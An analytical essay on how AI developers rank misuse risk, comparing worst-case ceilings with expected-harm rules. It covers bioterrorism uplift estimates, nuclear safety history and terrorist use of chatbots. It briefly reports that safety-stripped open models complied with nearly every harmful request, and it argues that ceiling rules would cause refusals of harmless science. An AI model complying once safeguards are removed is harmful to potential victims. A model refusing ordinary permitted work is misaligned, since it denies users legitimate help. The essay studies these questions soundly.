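OpenAI may soon change its higher threshold. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a new version of the Preparedness Framework was on the way. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the existing version on 1 September. OpenAI's compliance document, published in May, described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

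Anthropic uses severity to decide which threats its policy covers, and likelihood to decide whether safeguards are good enough. Google comes closest to a rule based on expected harm. Its main CBRN threshold is help to attackers with low to medium resources that results in "additional expected harm at severe scale". This could mean that the increase in average harm must itself be severe, or that any increase counts if it comes from severe events. A one-in-a-thousand chance of 100,000 deaths adds 100 expected deaths, which might fail the first test but would pass the second.

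The numerical thresholds also imply very different trade-offs between lives and money. SB 53 treats 50 casualties as equivalent to $1 billion, or $20 million per person. OpenAI's higher threshold implies around $100 million per person. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks, defined catastrophic harm as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, among other things. That implies $100,000 per death.

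The experts thought that if organisations carry on as they are, 18 of the 24 risks each had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. But a "catastrophe" could be a million deaths or one extremely expensive cyberattack, so nobody can convert these percentages into expected deaths.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, argue that a company should specify both the probability and the severity of the most risk it will accept. All twelve company frameworks they assessed scored below 25% on this point. Some of the frameworks have changed since, but Google still promises to bring risk to an "acceptable level" without defining that level.

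### Three ways to rank uplift

The simplest rule is to rank each kind of help by the highest toll it puts within an attacker's reach. A second rule ranks help by added expected harm:

added expected harm = sum of (yearly frequency with help − yearly frequency without help) × toll

A third gives extra weight to very large events by raising each toll to a power *b* greater than 1:

added weighted harm = sum of (yearly frequency with help − yearly frequency without help) × toll^b

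Setting *b* to 1 gives the second rule. As *b* rises, the largest tolls count for more, much as they do when safety engineers use a steeper limit line on an F–N chart.

In a 2025 survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 experienced forecasters to estimate the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The specialists' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a team of top virologists on a troubleshooting test.

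An increase of 1.2 percentage points adds 1,200 expected deaths a year if every such epidemic kills 100,000 people, the lowest toll the question allows, and 120,000 if each one kills 10 million.

As a hypothetical example for the other side, suppose AI help raises the toll of 1,000 conventional attacks a year from two deaths each to four. That would add 2,000 deaths a year, an increase of over a third on the 5,582 people terrorists killed in 2025.

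| Rule | Epidemic that kills 100,000 | Epidemic that kills 10 million | 1,000 conventional attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest toll in the example | 100,000 | 10 million | 4 |
| Added expected deaths a year | 1,200 | 120,000 | 2,000 |
| Added weighted harm, *b* = 1.2 | 12,000 | 3 million | 3,000 |

Under the ceiling rule, help with the epidemic is worse however unlikely the epidemic is. Under the expected-harm rule, the two kinds of help are equally bad if the epidemic kills about 167,000 people on average. The true average is probably well above that, since 100,000 is the minimum, so help with the epidemic is probably worse under this rule too. That ranking could change if the specialists' probabilities are much too high.

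Even a slight extra weight, with *b* at about 1.06, makes the epidemic come out worse at the minimum toll. With *b* at 1.2, each death in an epidemic of 100,000 counts ten times as much as a death on its own. One reason to accept such weights is that a huge disaster can overwhelm hospitals and governments, which causes further deaths. But if the estimated toll already includes those deaths, the weights count them twice.

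When the institute published the survey, tests suggested that an OpenAI model had already matched the virologists, which most of the specialists hadn't expected before 2030. That doesn't necessarily mean the higher estimate applies now. The specialists were guessing what such a score would mean in practice, and a test that AI passes years early may be a weaker sign of danger than they assumed. Trials with novices have since found much smaller gains than AI's test scores would suggest.

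The specialists also thought that safeguards on AI models and checks on orders for synthetic DNA would together bring the risk back down to 0.4%. If they are right, those measures would prevent 1,100 of the 1,200 extra deaths a year at the minimum toll. A ranking by the ceiling would not reflect this improvement, because the worst case would still be possible, though much less likely.

### Why severity might come first

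AI developers can learn much more from frequent attacks than from the absence of an epidemic. If AI added 2,000 deaths to a yearly total of about 5,600, the increase would probably show up in the statistics within a year or two, and developers could respond. But ten years without an epidemic would barely help them tell a yearly risk of 0.3% from one of 1.5%, because the chance of such a decade is 97% at the lower risk and 86% at the higher.

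They would learn more from the first epidemic, but too late. Stelling and colleagues point out that aviation and other dangerous industries improved gradually by learning from accidents. Some harms from AI could be irreversible or global, which would remove that opportunity. Deaths in a bombing are irreversible too, but a company can tighten its filters after the first few bombings, while tighter filters would not stop a contagious disease that is already spreading.

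The heavy tail of death tolls adds to the case, because analysts who rely on a record without a very large event will probably underestimate the harm AI assistance could cause.

Severity is also often easier to estimate than probability. If one attack could kill 10 million people and another 100, their expected harm is equal only if the first is 100,000 times less likely. An analyst who can't estimate either probability within a factor of 100 can still rank them sensibly by death toll, provided the probabilities don't differ too much. In the worked comparison, the attack with the smaller toll can have the higher expected harm because the frequencies differ so much. Its 1,000 attacks a year are over 80,000 times the added frequency of the epidemic.

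These reasons support giving rare catastrophes a lot of attention, but they don't support ignoring probability, as a strict ceiling rule does. If a model adds one in a million to the yearly chance of an epidemic that kills 10 million people, it adds ten expected deaths a year. Under the ceiling rule, this help is as bad as help that adds 120,000 expected deaths a year, and a biology textbook might be just as bad. A company that applied the rule consistently would have to refuse to help with a great deal of harmless and useful science.

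### The risk of looking only at the worst case

In *Overlooking the obvious* (Breaking Defense, September 2026), Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argues that AI companies focus too much on weapons of mass destruction. Terrorists already kill thousands of people a year with guns and explosives, so he thinks the most likely violent misuse of AI is to make conventional attacks more effective. He notes that the Islamic State has circulated a guide to AI tools among its supporters and trains people in person to use AI.

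Brobst compares pairs of attacks to show what better knowledge and planning might do. The Boston Marathon bombers killed five people by his count, and the Oklahoma City bombing killed 168. The San Bernardino attackers killed 14, and the Islamic State's attackers in Paris killed 130. If a dozen attacks a year were as deadly as the Oklahoma City bombing instead of the Boston bombing, they would kill about 2,000 more people, the same number as in the worked comparison.

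He attributes most of the gap within each pair to knowledge, planning and logistics. This probably overstates how much of the gap comes from things a chatbot can supply. The Paris attackers were a larger team backed by a terrorist organisation, while the San Bernardino attackers were a married couple, and the number of attackers strongly affects the death toll. His evidence shows that terrorists want to use AI, but it doesn't show that AI has made their attacks deadlier.

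His first recommendation is more persuasive than his examples. He wants companies to give conventional threats about as much importance as CBRN threats, and to consider a threat's probability as well as its magnitude. Considering both is a reason to use expected harm, but that wouldn't necessarily make conventional threats as important as CBRN threats. On the survey's figures, an epidemic with an average toll of a few million would still be a far bigger problem than 2,000 extra deaths from conventional attacks.

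Companies could also reply that their severity thresholds were never meant to cover every harm. OpenAI says its safeguards address many harms below its definition of severe, and Anthropic handles other risks through its usage policy. Brobst and the companies would then disagree about how much testing and staff time ordinary attacks should get, and neither side gives a figure.

Another reason to doubt the ceiling rule is that AI may mostly affect how often attacks are attempted and how often they succeed, rather than how severe they are. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) split the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism into the rate of attempts, their success rate and their severity. They judge it "likely or probable" that AI help with planning will increase the first two, but only a "realistic possibility" that it will increase severity, because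 attackers still face physical obstacles. On the British intelligence scale they use, those phrases mean roughly 55–75% and 40–50%, so the contrast is modest. The ratings also cover only whether each quantity will rise, not by how much. If they are right, a developer who looked only for worse attacks could miss the more likely effects of AI, which are more attempts and fewer failures.

People are also bad at taking probability into account when an outcome frightens them. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this "probability neglect" in a 2002 article of that name. He cites an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked people what they would pay to avoid various risks. When the chance rose from 1% to 99%, the amount the typical person would pay to avoid losing $20 rose from $1 to $18, but the amount to avoid a painful electric shock rose only from $7 to $10.

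An engineered plague is much more frightening than an electric shock, so company staff and politicians may well respond the same way to a one-in-a-thousand chance of one as to a one-in-a-million chance. Probability neglect is a reason to check a priority, but it doesn't prove the priority wrong, because people can reach the right answer out of fear. Sunstein himself has argued elsewhere for extra precautions against irreversible and catastrophic harm.

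### How nuclear regulators dealt with worst cases

American nuclear regulators faced a similar choice in the 1950s and 1960s. The Atomic Energy Commission judged reactors largely by their "maximum credible accident", usually a sudden break in the largest cooling pipe. If a plant could contain the radiation from that accident, regulators generally expected it to cope with lesser ones.

The word "credible" implied a judgement about probability. Engineers could always imagine something worse, such as the reactor vessel bursting, so they had to exclude some possibilities to get a worst case they could design for. AI developers who set a worst case for misuse also have to leave out outcomes that seem too far-fetched, so even a rule meant to ignore probability depends on a rough estimate of it.

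The 1975 *Reactor Safety Study*, led by the nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen, traced many sequences of failures and estimated how often each would occur. It found that small leaks, equipment faults and human errors contributed more to the risk of a meltdown than the large pipe break that had dominated safety planning. Four years later, part of the reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted after a valve stuck open and the operators misunderstood what was happening.

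The accident fitted the study's warning about small failures, but in 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis found that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated the uncertainty in its numbers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over from the Atomic Energy Commission, then withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary. It later returned to probabilistic methods, and in 1995 it adopted a policy of using them more widely. It also kept the older safety rules, so probabilistic calculation supplements worst-case planning.

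A probabilistic assessment can still miss the event that causes a disaster. In 2011, three reactors at Japan's Fukushima plant melted down because of a tsunami far higher than the plant was built to withstand. AI developers should expect more surprises of this kind than reactor engineers, who at least have records of how often pumps and valves fail. But the American experience suggests that a regulator who considers only one worst case can overlook more ordinary causes of disaster.

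### A model of one kind of attack

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, tries to turn test results for AI into an estimate of expected deaths. The model, which he built at GovAI, covers only epidemics that individuals or very small groups start deliberately. It multiplies six inputs:

expected deaths a year = A × L × (1 − O) × R × E × D

A is the number of people in a group. L is the share who could make a suitable virus in a laboratory, O is the share whom others would catch or stop, and R is the share who would try in a given year. E is the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic, and D is the number of deaths if it does.

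Righetti imagines an AI that coaches people in the laboratory and helps them plan an attack. It doesn't exist in this form; he uses it to work out how much a given test result should worry a developer. These are his central estimates for the two inputs that change:

| Group | People | Share able to make a virus | Would try, per million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhDs in laboratory biology | 150,000 | 20% → 40% | 0.3 → 0.3 |
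| Science and technology graduates | 20 million | 1% → 11% | 0.03 → 0.06 |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% → 1% | 0.01 → 0.02 |

The change raises the number of capable PhDs from 30,000 to 60,000 and the number of capable graduates from 200,000 to 2.2 million. If nobody stopped any of them, PhDs would account for about half of the expected attempts before the change and about a tenth after it. In this model, AI does most of its damage by making a very large number of people capable, each of whom is very unlikely to attack.

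Righetti estimates that the yearly chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected yearly deaths from 2,000 to 14,000. If AI also helped attackers find dangerous viruses, expected yearly deaths could reach 50,000. These figures assume no new safeguards and are very uncertain. With coaching alone, the 90% range is 1,200 to 305,000 deaths a year, and its low end is below the 2,000 deaths from the hypothetical conventional attacks.

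The weakest input is probably R, the share who would try. On Righetti's figures, an attempt that nobody stops would happen about once in 130 years without the AI and once in 19 years with it, so the historical record can hardly test either rate. He also assumes that help with planning makes graduates and others twice as likely to try, which no laboratory trial could confirm. Without that assumption, the expected number of attempts with the AI would be about 45% lower.

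The toll, D, is also very uncertain, ranging from 100,000 to 10 million deaths depending on the disease, the public response and how quickly vaccines became available. The share of people with the necessary skill, L, is the easiest to study, because researchers can measure how much AI helps novices with harmless stand-in tasks. In the trial that Hong's team ran with mid-2025 models, the AI group did no better than the control group on the central tasks, whereas Righetti imagines a gain of ten percentage points for graduates.

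Six subject experts and five experienced forecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their median probability rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, and expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000. Because they made these estimates while reviewing Righetti's work, their apparent agreement with him may partly reflect the influence of his numbers.

The phrase "expected deaths" is also slightly misleading here, because Righetti's central figures are the medians of his simulated results, not the averages. When a few results are enormous, the average is well above the median. If his uncertainty follows a log-normal curve, which his ranges roughly fit, the averages are about four times as high as the medians, and the increase would be about 50,000 deaths a year rather than 12,000. Someone who wants to minimise expected harm should use the average, even though it depends heavily on the most extreme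 and least certain results.

Righetti values the 12,000 extra deaths at about $100 billion and suggests that this meets OpenAI's definition of severe harm. But 12,000 is a yearly average that already accounts for how unlikely an epidemic is. His comparison therefore applies the expected-harm rule to a definition that describes how much harm occurs and doesn't mention probability. An epidemic that killed 2.5 million people, his central estimate, would easily meet the definition whether its yearly chance was 1% or 0.001%.

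### What developers would have to measure

Under a ceiling rule, developers would look for the most damaging thing that anyone could do with a model. They would give the model to leading experts with the best available tools, and a single success would be enough to raise the alarm. Vaccaro and colleagues treat infinite uplift, where AI lets someone do a task they couldn't do at all without it, as a warning flag, and this fits the approach well. Developers wouldn't need to know how many people might attack or how often ordinary users succeed.

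Under an expected-harm rule, AI companies would have to run trials with typical users, track how often people get past the safeguards, and test how much their models help with conventional attacks as well as with CBRN weapons. They would also need estimates of how many people would attempt an attack, which governments and the police are better placed to supply. Brobst recommends that companies work with both to find accounts that people use for illegal purposes, which might also improve those estimates.

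Trials would also have to be much larger. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters for safety, and give a fivefold uplift as an example. If about 6.6% of people succeed without AI, as in Hong's trial, a study that meets this standard for a fivefold uplift needs roughly 50 people in each group. For a 1.42-fold uplift, the trial's central estimate for a typical task, it needs about 2,500 in each group. The smaller study is enough for a developer who only wants to find dramatic new abilities. Under the expected-harm rule, the smaller uplift could matter too, since a 42% increase in a large risk may cause many deaths.

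Whichever rule developers used, they would have to agree on what to compare AI with. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021. For new weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing its models with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, and Google uses a world without generative AI. The same model could therefore show more uplift at one company than at another. When Google decides whether to release a model, it also considers what rival models can already do. This is a reasonable way to estimate the effect of one release, but if every company does this, each can call its own contribution small while the total risk keeps growing.

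The third rule requires everything the second does, plus the probability of each size of toll and a value for *b*. Developers can't find *b* by testing, because it expresses how much worse a society thinks it is to lose many people at once. They would have to publish it before they saw the results. Otherwise, in the worked comparison, a company could choose between a *b* of 1 and 1.2 to justify either ranking at the minimum toll.

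## Where does the comparison between weapons and AI fail?

The argument from the ceiling is based on evidence about guns, knives and bombs, but its conclusion is about AI. Even if the evidence is right, the conclusion might not follow, because helping someone is different from giving them a weapon. Some of the differences make the worst case a better guide for AI than it is for weapons, and others make it a worse one.

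### What an analogy is for

Researchers disagree about which comparisons to use for AI risk. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Critics of the comparison object that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, whereas AI has uses across the whole economy, changes quickly and, as software, is hard to detect. Hatz answers that comparing even very different things can be useful, for example as a warning about policies that failed. She adds that past plans for nuclear control make ambitious plans for AI easier to discuss. That doesn't make the plans right, and her sample probably leans towards people who found the comparison helpful, because she selected works that drew lessons from the nuclear case.

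David Manheim argues in *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* that disease is a poor model for AI risk. Pathogens attack bodies, which barely change and which scientists have studied intensively, while AI could do harm through computers, infrastructure, courts or politics. Governments also have a treaty against biological weapons, safety rules for laboratories and systems for reporting outbreaks. AI had almost nothing comparable when Manheim wrote, though California and the EU have since introduced some rules.

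One reader replied that a comparison is good or bad only for a particular point, since two people may have nearly identical hearts and very different tastes in films. Manheim answered that people use the comparison between weapons and AI carelessly, for instance by saying that AI needs the same regulation as pathogens. The reader's standard is more useful for testing an argument, though Manheim may well be right about how people talk. By that standard, a difference between weapons and AI matters here only if it affects whether the worst possible death toll is a good way to judge AI assistance.

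Manheim also set aside the use of AI to make biological weapons. In that case the danger is a disease, so the lessons from disease apply directly.

### One tool, many methods

An AI model can assist with almost any attack method, while a gun is a single method whose capacity for harm stays roughly the same for as long as it works. Antonia Juelich, a Cambridge researcher who interviewed former Boko Haram members, told the Washington Examiner (*How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence*, 2026) that the group treated AI as a general-purpose technology and asked it all kinds of everyday questions.

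This makes a whole model's ceiling nearly useless for ranking models. Suppose two models both give slight help with a method that could kill 100,000 people, and the second also adds one death to each of 1,000 conventional attacks a year. They have the same ceiling, but the second causes 1,000 more deaths a year.

The best reply is that the argument is about kinds of help, and a company can refuse one kind while allowing another. That works for deciding what a chatbot should answer, but not for deciding whether to release a model, because that decision covers everything the model can do.

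AI models are replaced quickly, which is a practical reason to judge them by the ceiling. The trial by Hong and colleagues took place in mid-2025, and its results came out in early 2026. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Anthropic released a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, at almost the same time as the results. Developers can't easily estimate how much a model helps typical users before its successor arrives, but a few experts can look for its most dangerous abilities fairly quickly.

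Some models also stay in circulation after better ones appear. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) identifies the speed at which AI spreads as its key difference from nuclear technology, since models spread easily once a developer publishes their weights (the numbers that make a model work). Copies of a model also don't wear out, unlike the old ammunition magazines that owners could keep under the US ban of 1994. A developer who publishes weights therefore has to consider what people might do with them years later, using tools that don't exist yet, as well as how people typically use the model today.

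Copies of an AI model may not keep its safeguards. Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that tracks how extremists use technology, tested 27 leading models and found that open models stripped of their safety controls complied with almost every request.

### The attacker's other problems

A bullet injures the victim directly. AI improves what the attacker knows and plans, and the attacker still has to do everything else. If the two parts are independent, the chance that an attack succeeds is

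P(success) = K × M,

where K is the chance of getting the knowledge and planning right, and M is the chance that everything else works out, including materials, practical skill and secrecy. Perfect advice raises K to 1, so it can multiply the chance of success by at most 1/K. If one attacker in ten would have managed K unaided, AI can make success up to ten times as likely. If half would have, it can only double it.

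Suppose K is 1 in 10, M is 1 in 1,000, and a successful attack kills 100,000 people. Perfect advice raises the expected death toll of an attempt from 10 to 100. That is a serious increase, but a ranking by worst-case death toll treats the advice as if it caused all 100,000 deaths.

Readers of *Some of my predictable updates on AI*, a forum post with forecasts for 2024, argued about how much K matters. One objected that language models raise the risk of biological attacks only if a lack of laboratory knowledge is what holds attackers back, and cited a paper arguing that the main obstacle is research that requires purpose and a lot of resources. The post's author became "much less certain" and settled on the narrower view that language models would make attacks cheaper and let more people attempt them, but wouldn't necessarily raise the "severity ceiling" in the next two or three years.

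Those years are nearly over, and the public evidence mostly fits the forecast. But the forecast covered only a short period, and its author thought later systems might well raise the ceiling.

"Cheaper but no worse" also applies only to the method ceiling, because cheaper help can still raise many people's actor ceilings. The philosopher Toby Ord similarly points out that wider access enlarges the pool of people that might include someone who wants to kill everyone. *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, part of a sceptical series on such warnings, quotes his estimate that the pool could become "thousands or millions of times larger".

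Ord's argument is the best reply to the view that cheaper attacks are a minor worry. But advice alone could multiply the number of people able to succeed by a thousand only if fewer than one in a thousand had the knowledge before, and only if the newcomers could also overcome the other obstacles. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed worried more about sophisticated attackers than about novices. This fits the formula, because a trained scientist with a laboratory already has a much higher M.

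Brian Fishman, who used to lead Facebook's work against terrorist groups, argues in *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism* (2026) that making violence easier to commit can matter as much as making it deadlier. He writes that raising the floor "is as revolutionary as blowing away the ceiling", and compares the AK-47 rifle with nuclear weapons. (He discloses a commercial interest, since his company sells safety services to AI developers.) The rifle changed warfare because so many people had one, although one person with a rifle can kill only a tiny fraction of the people a nuclear bomb can. If AI is more like the rifle, ranking AI assistance by the most harm it could enable will miss most of its effect.

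### Tolls that depend on the response

Most weapons do their damage at one time and place. A contagious disease can keep killing after the attacker is dead or in prison, and its toll depends heavily on how other people respond.

Epidemiologists write R for the average number of people each infected person infects. If R stays below 1, an outbreak that begins with 10 cases reaches an average total of

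10 / (1 − R).

That is 20 cases if R is 0.5, 100 if it is 0.9 and 1,000 if it is 0.99. If R is above 1, an outbreak can keep growing until immunity or public measures bring R down. So the same disease, with the same number of first cases, could infect a few dozen people or millions.

Epidemics have killed far more people than anyone could with a gun. Transformer cites an estimate that smallpox killed five to eight million Aztecs in 1519 and 1520, mostly without any plan by the Europeans who brought it. Such tolls are the best reason to give the worst-case death toll extra weight for some kinds of AI help. Nothing stops a disease the way running out of targets, time or ammunition stops a gunman.

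The worst-case death toll is also harder to define. For a mass stabbing, it depends on how many attackers there are and whether people can escape. For a disease, it depends on vaccines, hospitals and how quickly somebody notices the outbreak. In 2025 the US government cut nearly a quarter of its health department's staff. If that slows the response to an epidemic, the worst-case toll has risen even though AI hasn't changed. Two developers could test the same model, assume different public health responses and get very different worst-case tolls.

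Manheim is fairly optimistic here, because people have spent decades learning how to limit outbreaks. Readers objected that immunology is still poorly understood, and that pathogens can attack crops as well as people. Fishman thinks terrorists may prefer to use biology to disrupt society rather than destroy it, which would do a lot of harm that isn't counted in a ranking by deaths.

None of this applies to methods that can't spread. Company policies often group chemical weapons and toxins with contagious diseases, but contagion supports a special rule only for the diseases. A special rule for other CBRN weapons needs separate evidence that their worst-case death tolls are high.

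### No record of the feared attack

Clauset and colleagues compared weapons using 10,878 attacks that hurt someone, but as of early December 2026 there was no publicly known case of AI helping somebody carry out a mass-casualty biological attack. Transformer reported early in the year that none had happened. In September, Guerra wrote in *Newly created viruses are a warning* (2026) that scientists had used AI to produce new viruses, and called for better defences before AI-enabled bioweapons become "demonstrably effective".

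There are few biological attacks to learn from, with or without AI. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen in history, compared with a huge number of cyberattacks. Binder's database has 28 attacks and attempts since 1990, so the two must be counting slightly different things. Either count is too small for researchers to tell whether lack of knowledge is what has prevented more attacks.

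For conventional attacks with AI help, data are starting to accumulate:

- Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 public cases in which AI assisted terrorism or mass violence, according to Deutscher Präventionstag (2026), a German crime-prevention organisation. It links them to more than 70 deaths.
- ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, published in October 2026 by a counter-terrorism institute in The Hague, identifies at least eleven plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025.
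- Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) describes research by Broekaert and Webber, who found a significant rise in such plots during 2025.

The first figures show roughly two deaths per AI-linked case, about the same as for terrorist attacks in general. But the link doesn't show that AI caused the deaths, because the number of such cases would also rise if attackers started using chatbots along with everyone else.

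Juelich's study, based on 57 interviews with 27 former Boko Haram members, has the same limit. Interviewees described practical gains, but HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* notes that the study doesn't measure how much AI improved the group's abilities or claim that AI enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. OECD's *AI Chatbots Used by Terrorist Groups to Plan Attacks and Manufacture Weapons* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, calls the role of AI "pivotal", which is more than Juelich's evidence supports.

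The age of the models is uncertain too. Small Wars Journal dates the interviews to 2023–2025, and the Washington Examiner to 2025 and 2026.

The missing data are a problem for both the ceiling rule and the expected-harm rule. Olvera adds that advocacy and policy organisations, which have an incentive to focus on worst cases, produce much of the public writing.

Juelich argues that the focus on catastrophic scenarios has drawn attention away from what terrorists actually do with AI. She is probably right that conventional use deserves more study. But if governments ranked harms by the available evidence, they would rank frequent harms higher simply because those produce more evidence.

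Requests for help are another possible source of data. Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, reports that Anthropic disclosed five cases in which users hid their country while asking for help to enhance pathogens or toxins. People hide their location for many reasons, so the five cases don't show that anyone planned an attack. But an AI company could count such requests every month, long before there are enough attacks to analyse.

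### Switching to a more ambitious method

Attackers who lose access to guns tend to switch to weaker weapons, so in homicide research substitution usually means fewer deaths per attack. AI could cause the opposite switch by persuading some attackers to attempt a bigger kind of attack that usually fails.

Suppose 100 people a year attack with a reliable method and kill three people each, 300 in total. AI then leads 20 of them to try an ambitious method instead, which kills 1,000 people if it works and nobody if it doesn't. The other 80 still kill 240 people a year.

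| Chance that an ambitious attack works | Years in which none works | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody switches | – | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98% | 260 |
| 1 in 333 | 94% | 300 |
| 1 in 100 | 82% | 440 |

In all three cases with a switch, deaths fall to 240 in most years and jump to at least 1,240 in the others. The switch raises average deaths only if the ambitious method works more often than once in 333 attempts. Under a ranking by worst-case death tolls, AI's influence would count as harmful in every case, including the one where it saves 40 lives a year on average.

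If each ambitious attack has a 1 in 100 chance of success, there is a 13% chance that none will succeed in a given decade. The records would then make it look as if AI had prevented 600 deaths, although it had raised the expected toll by 1,400.

There is some evidence that ambitious attack methods can fall short. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, cites a count of more than 40 plots and incidents involving the poison ricin since the late 1970s, none of which caused mass casualties. Some of the people involved might have killed more with a gun, though others may never have got as far as an attack. According to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*, one Boko Haram faction used AI to copy a motorcycle stunt from a film, and eighteen fighters died in training while eight managed the jump.

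Most of the evidence suggests that terrorists don't switch methods easily. Broekaert and Clarke describe Audrey Kurth Cronin's theory that violent extremists typically adopt technologies that are cheap, simple and easy to buy. A former Boko Haram fighter told Juelich that AI was valuable because "trial and error can kill you". A group that values AI for this reason would use it mainly to make familiar methods more dependable.

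The table's rows that show expected deaths falling also depend on two assumptions that could be wrong. The first is that AI diverts existing attackers. If it instead recruits 20 new ones, expected deaths rise at any success rate above zero. The second is that AI doesn't change the success rate, but the help that leads people to try the ambitious method may also make it work more often. Even if both assumptions hold, someone who thinks a single attack with 1,000 deaths is worse than 1,000 separate killings would object to the switch at some success rates below 1 in 333. This difference therefore weakens the case for a strict ceiling rule, but it isn't a reason to welcome ambitious attackers.

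### Defenders and lawful users

Guns, knives and many chemicals have lawful uses. AI differs mainly in that it has more of them, and some resemble the harmful uses more closely. In *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism*, Chivers (2026) quotes a Google DeepMind researcher who said that the information AI uses to make a vaccine can also "create a bioweapon". In Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina describes how AI is changing public health work and the systems that watch for outbreaks.

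If we judge harmful help by its worst outcome, it seems we must also judge beneficial help by its best outcome to be consistent. A model that might help to start an epidemic might also help to stop one, and comparing the two extremes doesn't settle whether to release it. The developer would need to know how likely each outcome is, which a rule based only on extreme outcomes leaves out. Defence also tends to be slower, because an attacker needs only one success, while a vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and administered before it protects many people.

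For narrow restrictions, however, the lawful uses of AI may favour focusing on worst-case death tolls. Relatively few people need detailed help with the most dangerous pathogens, and companies could give those people separate access. The Nuclear Threat Initiative has recommended that developers of biological design tools limit the riskier ones to verified users. Manheim would go further and leave the microbiology of infectious diseases out of the training data for language models. He told Transformer that this would make the models less useful for some research, but said, "I suspect that trade off is worth it."

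Help with conventional attacks is harder to restrict without also blocking harmless requests. According to HSToday, some of what Boko Haram asked for was general information with many innocent uses. A company that tried to block all such information would refuse ordinary questions about vehicles, maps and chemistry from a very large number of people, and attackers could often find the same answers elsewhere. A company could therefore reasonably put its strictest filters on help with contagious diseases, even if it expected conventional attacks to kill more people, because those filters would inconvenience far fewer people for each death they prevented. Whether that holds depends on how many deaths each filter would prevent, and nobody has published a good estimate.
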